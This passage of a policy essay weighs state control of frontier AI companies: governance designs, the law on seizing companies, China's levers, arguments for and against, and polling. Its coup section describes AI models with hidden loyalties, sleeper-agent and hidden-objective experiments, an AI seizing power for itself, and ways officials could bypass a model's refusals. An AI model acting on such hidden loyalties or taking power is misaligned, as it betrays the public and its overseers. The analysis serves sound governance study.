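The proposal predicts that Washington will reject all three, make the decisions itself and consult its allies. Allies would rely on terms agreed before they joined and on the threat to leave. That threat is serious as long as the project needs new chips and chipmaking machines. It is weaker coming from a country that has contributed mainly money, which it may not get back. Britain and Canada helped with the original Manhattan Project, and the United States shut both out of its nuclear decisions after the war.

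### Three designs and the six questions

| Question | Sanders's fund | Hastings-Woodhouse's national project | Allied partnership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the body, and who picks them? | Seven commissioners; the president, from Congress's list, with the Senate's consent | Technical experts; probably the president, with the Senate's consent | American officials decide; allies and companies advise |
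| What gives it power? | A statute | A statute | Agreements between governments, and contracts |
| What can it see? | What shareholders and directors can demand | Data centres, staff and internal reports | Everything, for the US government; risk assessments and test results, for allies |
| What can it stop? | Company decisions that need a vote | Training, internal use and new permissions | Any work, for the US government; only their own contributions, for allies |
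| Who can overrule or dismiss it? | Congress, by changing the law | Congress, by changing the law; dismissal rules not settled | The US president |
| To whom does it answer? | Congress and the public | Congress, partly through an inspector general | Each member's own legislature |

### Seizing a company

All of these plans assume that the companies agree or that Congress passes a law. A president in a hurry might try to act without either, as Harry Truman did in April 1952. The Korean War was under way and steelworkers were about to strike, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

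The Supreme Court ruled against Truman in June, six to three, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. The majority held that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither authorized Truman's seizure of the mills. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in labour disputes. The owners got their mills back, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

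Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has become the usual guide to such cases. He thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action, uncertain when Congress was silent, and weakest when the president acted against its wishes. A president who seized an AI company today would have little authorisation from Congress. The Defense Production Act once allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Selective Service Act of 1948 still allows the president to take over a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", and it is far from clear that an AI model is either.

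The government would also have to pay for any company it took over, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation, normally the market price, when private property is taken for public use. Anthropic was worth more than $2 trillion when its shares began trading, and OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. At those valuations, the two would cost at least $3.4 trillion, nearly half of what the federal government spends in a year.

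A temporary seizure would cost less, but the compensation could still be large. During the Second World War the army took over a laundry in Omaha, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1949 that the owners deserved payment for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. Taking only a copy of the weights might also require compensation, because the court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can be property. The amount would be hard to set, because the company might lose very little if the copy stayed in a vault, but the original could become almost worthless if officials gave the copy to competitors.

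Sanders describes his proposed transfer of stock as a tax, and the government does not compensate people for taxes. The companies would almost certainly argue that taking half the shares of a few businesses is a seizure rather than a tax.

Even a lawful, fully compensated seizure would not guarantee that the staff stayed. In 1952 the steelworkers were willing to work for the government, and their dispute was with the owners. AI researchers might instead side with their company's leaders, as OpenAI's staff did when they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, and California does not enforce most noncompete agreements. Many researchers own shares in their companies, so the compensation would make them rich enough to leave. Others are foreign citizens who might not qualify for a security clearance.

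The government could reduce the losses by keeping the company as a contractor, the way it runs Los Alamos and most of its other nuclear laboratories. Their staff are not civil servants, so federal pay scales do not limit their salaries. But if a private company employs the scientists and the state directs the work, the result is close to soft nationalisation, which the government could have had without the lawsuit.

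### China's levers

The Chinese state also controls AI companies mostly without owning them. One tool is the "special management share", a small stake with unusual rights, much like a golden share. In 2021 a state-backed investor took 1 per cent of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns the video app Douyin and makes Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. The investor appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors, who reportedly has a say over business strategy and over what appears on ByteDance's Chinese platforms. State investors have bought similar stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Weibo.

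Registration affects far more AI companies. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require a company whose public chatbot could influence opinion to assess the chatbot's security and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials also test the model, and companies wait for them to accept it before launching publicly. The regulator had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

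The tests mostly cover the content of a model's answers, so a model could pass them and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers must find at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers acceptable, and the model must decline at least 95 per cent of the questions it is supposed to refuse. The standard's list of risks includes discrimination and breaches of privacy, but its first category is content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system.

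The 2023 rules do not apply to models that a company keeps for its own research or to services it offers only abroad. They therefore give the regulator a power over launches in China that is close to the licensing power Senator Schiff wants for the United States, but much less control over training and internal use, where OpenAI's accident happened.

Chinese officials have ways to influence AI developers besides registration. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work. City governments have invested in developers such as Zhipu, which gives local officials a financial interest in their success. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. This partly addresses the problem of staff leaving, but American courts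 would be unlikely to allow such a restriction as a general rule.

The Chinese government's control over a model weakens once a company publishes the model's weights, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3. People abroad can retrain their copies to answer questions that Chinese regulators would want the model to refuse. The government could forbid such releases but has so far tolerated them, perhaps because they spread Chinese technology abroad.

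## Whether state control serves the public

China's government already has much of the power over AI companies that American supporters of nationalisation want, and it uses some of it to keep chatbots from criticising the political system. American officials could abuse such power differently. Private control has a similar problem because it leaves a few executives in charge of a technology that affects everyone.

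### Arguments for state control

The public did not elect the people who run AI companies. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and says the "tech oligarchs" who control it cannot be trusted. Some of those executives partly agree. Sam Altman said in March 2026 that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

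Altman's company is more cautious in its official proposals. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that democratic governments must set the rules and that no single laboratory should decide how fast AI advances. It would require the most capable models to be tested by CAISI before release, but CAISI could only recommend changes. The developer would still decide whether to release the model, and could do so without the results if CAISI missed its deadline.

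One reply to Ackerman is that winning an election gives a government limited powers under the law, and that voters can control an industry without owning it. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, can keep a privately made medicine off the market. That answers the case for nationalisation, but it also counts against OpenAI, which doesn't want CAISI to have a comparable power.

A second argument is that outsiders bear much of the risk. Ackerman cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Ackerman also claims that Anthropic's draft bill would permit a model to kill up to 50 people. That claim is unfair, because limiting when officials may block a model does not make smaller harms lawful. But he is right that the public can't see inside the laboratories and so can't tell whether warnings like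 Hubinger's are honest or a way to impress investors.

Governments also impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. Between 1951 and 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission set off about 100 nuclear explosions above ground in Nevada, while assuring people downwind that they were safe. Congress apologised and offered compensation in 1990. A state AI laboratory racing against China could easily give similar assurances.

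Foreign espionage is a stronger argument for state control. OpenAI acknowledges that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons experts and secure computing facilities that no company can match. A company defending its weights against a foreign intelligence service therefore needs the state's help. But officials can warn the company, vet its staff and lend it a secure data centre without taking over. Governments lose secrets too. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb. In 2017 hackers disrupted British hospitals with a tool stolen from the National Security Agency.

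Supporters of nationalisation also want the public to share the profits. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that technology executives can hardly call it unfair for the public to take a share of their companies when they themselves predict devastating job losses. Opponents reply that ordinary taxes could raise the money without giving officials influence over the companies. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50 per cent public stake a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Shares have an advantage over a profits tax, because many AI companies have no profits to tax. However, a government that counts on those shares rising has a reason to oppose delays for safety.

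In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the government should take over the two companies if investors abandon them, and align their models to democratic values. So far, investors have backed at least Anthropic. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, published on Schneier on Security, the two agree with the senator that the most urgent danger from AI is the concentration of power and wealth among its owners, but they reject his fund as the remedy.

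### Arguments against it

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases his case on what happened when the US government directed other industries. He relies on the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with those of existing companies. President Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn decided that the industry's capture of the board was beyond repair and helped Congress abolish it. Thierer sees the same pattern in telephones and broadcasting, where licences and price controls protected monopolies and left consumers with fewer choices.

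But Congress did not abolish the Federal Aviation Administration, which went on regulating safety while fares fell and flying became safer. Kahn's experience is therefore a better argument against officials choosing which AI companies succeed than against officials testing dangerous models. The government has also produced new technology, including the Pentagon's ARPANET, which grew into the internet. *The national security case for public AI*, a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites the economist Mariana Mazzucato's work on such programmes to argue that public AI would increase innovation. A sceptical reader asked for a fuller explanation of why government involvement would speed up AI, which is a fair request because American developers already have plenty of money.

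In August 1918 the US Post Office took over the country's telephone and telegraph companies. It soon raised charges, and it returned the networks to the companies after a year. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, was already using a wartime law to keep socialist and antiwar publications out of the mail. One year that included the end of a war is little evidence of how well a state would run AI, but the episode shows that a government may put an official who censors one medium in charge of another.

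Political misuse is Thierer's most serious worry. He describes how Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war and over jokes about Trump. Officials with a stake in an AI company could similarly press it over what its chatbot tells millions of people. One reply is that private ownership did not protect the broadcasters from Carr's threats. Private owners can also distort a model's answers. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Still, people who distrust Grok can switch to another chatbot, which they could not do under a state monopoly.

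State control would also bring more secrecy. Companies already hide a lot, and freedom-of-information law does not cover them, but an employee who leaks their secrets usually risks a lawsuit rather than the prison sentence that leaking classified information can bring. The public might therefore hear even less about a dangerous model in a government laboratory than about one at OpenAI.

Finally, a takeover that merged the laboratories would remove rivals that can find one another's mistakes. Amazon's researchers, for example, found a weakness in Anthropic's Fable 5 that government testers had missed. Competition also discourages companies from spending time on safety, but a legal duty to test models would reduce that pressure without merging the companies.

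### How a few people could seize power

The most serious objection to state control is that it could help a leader escape every check on their power. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe how this might happen. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, hacking, planning and persuasion, and is far more capable than any that existed when they wrote.

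One argument about state control starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders. In established democracies, many of these people would refuse to help in a coup. Replacing them with machines would remove their power to refuse. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign threat hurriedly buys robot soldiers that are trained to follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders.

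A leader could seize power with only a small part of the army if the rest of the armed forces stayed out of it. Davidson and colleagues point out that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

A leader could also do a lot without weapons. Governments rarely have the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a president could have every opponent investigated while sparing allies, and civil servants could do little to stop this by striking.

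AI systems could have hidden loyalties, working for somebody else while appearing to serve their users. The head of a laboratory could order the AI systems that do its research to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model would pass the loyalty on to its successors, and the armed forces might eventually buy one of them. This would be hard to do today, because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice, but fewer colleagues would be involved once AI did most of the research.

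Some experimental evidence supports this step. Researchers have trained "sleeper agents", models that hide a harmful goal until a particular signal appears. In a 2025 experiment, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked several teams to find it. The teams that could study the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. These hidden goals were much simpler than the loyalties Davidson and colleagues fear, but the result suggests that auditors need more access than a customer has.

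The last step is to keep the best AI for a small group. Rising costs or a government merger could reduce the number of frontier developers, and one of them could then pull far ahead. Davidson estimates a 40 per cent chance that better software alone would bring three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research. A four-month lead would then be like having ChatGPT when everyone else had GPT-2, its much weaker predecessor. The 40 per cent figure deserves little weight because it forecasts something nobody has observed. But even a smaller lead could matter if the leader had models for hacking and strategy that nobody else could use.

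These steps could reinforce one another. With exclusive access to an expert AI adviser, a president could ask which military systems would obey an illegal order, and so avoid the uncertainty that deters many plotters. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong saw a further danger, which ought to worry would-be dictators too: someone who used AI to seize power would have to trust it and could not easily have people supervise it, so the AI might take power for itself.

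The robot army is the most speculative part, since no major power has replaced most of its soldiers with machines. Surveillance and selective prosecution require much less new technology. Davidson and colleagues do not estimate how many leaders would try to seize power, so the overall risk is hard to judge. However, constitutions already limit presidents' powers without relying on such an estimate.

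### Whether companies are as dangerous

All of this could also apply to a company. Davidson and colleagues name the heads of AI projects, along with heads of state and military officials, as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. A chief executive is in the best position to plant a hidden loyalty in the models, because the company trains them. Getting weapons would be harder for the executive. In one scenario, a company with trillions of dollars and its own robot factories builds an army of tiny drones when the government tries to break it up.

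A president already commands the armed forces and can declare an emergency and classify the evidence. The president still needs people to obey orders, but AI could remove that need. Company leaders also depend on their staff. OpenAI's board could not keep Sam Altman out in 2023 because employees threatened to leave, but resignations would be less of a threat to a company whose AI did most of the work.

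A single government-run project would let the same administration train the models, decide who could use them and command the forces that relied on them. No outside laboratory would know enough to audit the work, and any AI systems that helped with the audit might share any hidden loyalty in the models. Davidson and colleagues accept that one project could ease the race between companies, spend more on safety and protect the weights better. They would still avoid it unless other dangers made it necessary, and they prefer partnerships with private companies to nationalisation.

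The argument that state control of AI could enable a coup is much weaker against regulation. An agency that can block a model but can't use it gains little that would help in a coup, although a president might threaten to block a company's models unless the company did him favours. A government worried about concentrated power could therefore give one agency the right to stop a model, buy AI for the armed forces from several independent developers, and let no single office control all of it.

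### Safeguards on a government that holds powerful AI

Suppose the US government has taken custody of Heron, the imaginary model that breaks into corporate networks, and a president wants to use it against the opposition party's computers. A determined president could remove many safeguards, but Davidson and colleagues argue that even a removable safeguard might prevent an attempt, because some leaders would seize power only if they found it easy. They also note that a government cannot change a supplier's terms of service by itself. However, the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic shows how hard a government can press a supplier that insists on its terms.

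The first safeguard is to require several approvals for sensitive uses, so that no one person can send Heron into a network. Davidson and colleagues suggest that several officials should have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective. A president could get around this by appointing loyalists or dividing one large operation into many small ones. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered that the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal be fired. The attorney general and his deputy refused and left office, but the next official in line carried out the order. Still, the refusals alerted the public, and Nixon resigned the following August.

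If the government published the rules it trained Heron to follow, people would know how the model was meant to behave, and it would be harder for officials to secretly instruct it to favour the ruling party. But officials could publish one set of rules and train the model on another, or put important exceptions in a classified annex. To detect this, auditors would need the training data as well as the model. They could also record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would reveal whether someone later substituted different weights, but not whether the model already favoured the ruling party when the fingerprint was recorded.

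An inspector general investigates an agency from inside, and could read the records of who used Heron and why. This would help if officials had hidden an abuse from their superiors or from Congress. But the defense secretary can block some investigations by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, and a president can dismiss inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. That September a federal judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

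If members of Congress could examine classified AI systems, the executive would no longer be the only branch that knew what Heron could do. Davidson and colleagues want members of all major parties to have this access. The executive could comply by briefing only a few legislators who are not allowed to consult experts. After such a briefing on a secret surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not ask his staff. Legislators would therefore need engineers with security clearances, and the right to have those engineers run their own tests.

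Courts can stop an unlawful use and compensate its victims, if the victims know about it. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not show that the government was likely to intercept their messages. The opposition party might have the same trouble with Heron. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) also argues that the rules of due process and judicial review presuppose human decision-makers. A judge can ask an official for reasons, but an official who simply followed an AI system's recommendation may not know the reasons for it. Congress could require officials to record each important decision and let a court with security-cleared lawyers inspect the record before the operation begins.

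An AI that refused illegal orders would replace some of the refusals that now come from people. Heron would refuse to enter the party's computers even if every official in the room agreed. But the law is often unclear, and a model may know only what its users tell it. The president's staff could tell Heron that foreign spies had taken over the party's network. They could also restart Heron and rephrase the request thousands of times, and it would not remember refusing, as a soldier would. If that failed, engineers could retrain the model or use a copy without safeguards. Davidson and colleagues therefore want strict limits on such copies, and they want models to refuse to help insert secret loyalties into AI systems. Wrongly refusing a lawful order in wartime could also lead to deaths, so it would be better for Congress than for a supplier to decide what a model must refuse.

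Public members on an oversight committee could ask why the government needed to enter the party's network, which hacking specialists might consider outside their job. They would be most useful if everyone else on the committee had the same career interests. An administration could weaken their oversight by choosing agreeable members, denying members security clearances or moving the real discussion elsewhere. It could also dismiss members. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance programmes, leaving it with too few members to take most formal action. Members chosen by several institutions would be harder to replace all at once if the law also protected them from dismissal.

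### Whom the public trusts

Most Americans want the government to control AI more strictly but doubt that it will do a good job. In an AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). But 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.

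The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adults conducted in June and July. Of those surveyed, 68 per cent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, rather than too much or about the right amount, as did 58 per cent of Republicans. An earlier survey of 1,330 adults, reported in the centre's *AI Topline* (2026), asked whether the federal government or the states should take the lead. In that survey, 52 per cent chose the federal government and 15 per cent chose the states, but a third were not sure.

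Two-thirds of Americans doubt that government policy will ensure AI is used appropriately, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults in May (Elektrine's *CBS News poll finds most doubt government will ensure AI used appropriately* (2026)). Party loyalty seems to affect the answers. In February, Pew asked how confident people were in the government "to regulate use of AI effectively", and found that Democrats had become more sceptical than Republicans (Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026)).

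Most people do not trust the companies either. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. In a June survey of 1,002 registered voters, more saw big technology companies than big government as the greater threat to the country, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026). In a December 2025 Fox News poll on who should oversee AI, 28 per cent of voters chose the industry, 26 per cent state governments, 24 per cent Congress and only 11 per cent the president.

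Independent checks are more popular than any of these. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86 per cent support independent safety standards for AI companies. In a 2025 Gallup survey summarised by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI products. Independence is easy to support in a poll, though, because pollsters need not specify who would appoint or pay the experts.

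Support for public ownership depends heavily on the wording. In June 2026, 69 per cent of 1,690 adults polled by Verasight approved of making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public wealth fund, according to The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half*. A year earlier, only 23 per cent of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to take "a significant ownership stake in a private company" (Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025)). Yet in another poll that month, reported by The Washington Times (2025), 62 per cent said the government "should have a stake" in national security firms that receive taxpayers' money. People seem to like a share of the gains more than the idea of government ownership.

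Voters like government use of AI even less. The Rainey Center's *Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* found that more voters disapproved than approved of each government use in its survey, including law enforcement and immigration. None of these polls included a question about who should hold a model's weights, so they offer little guidance on custody.
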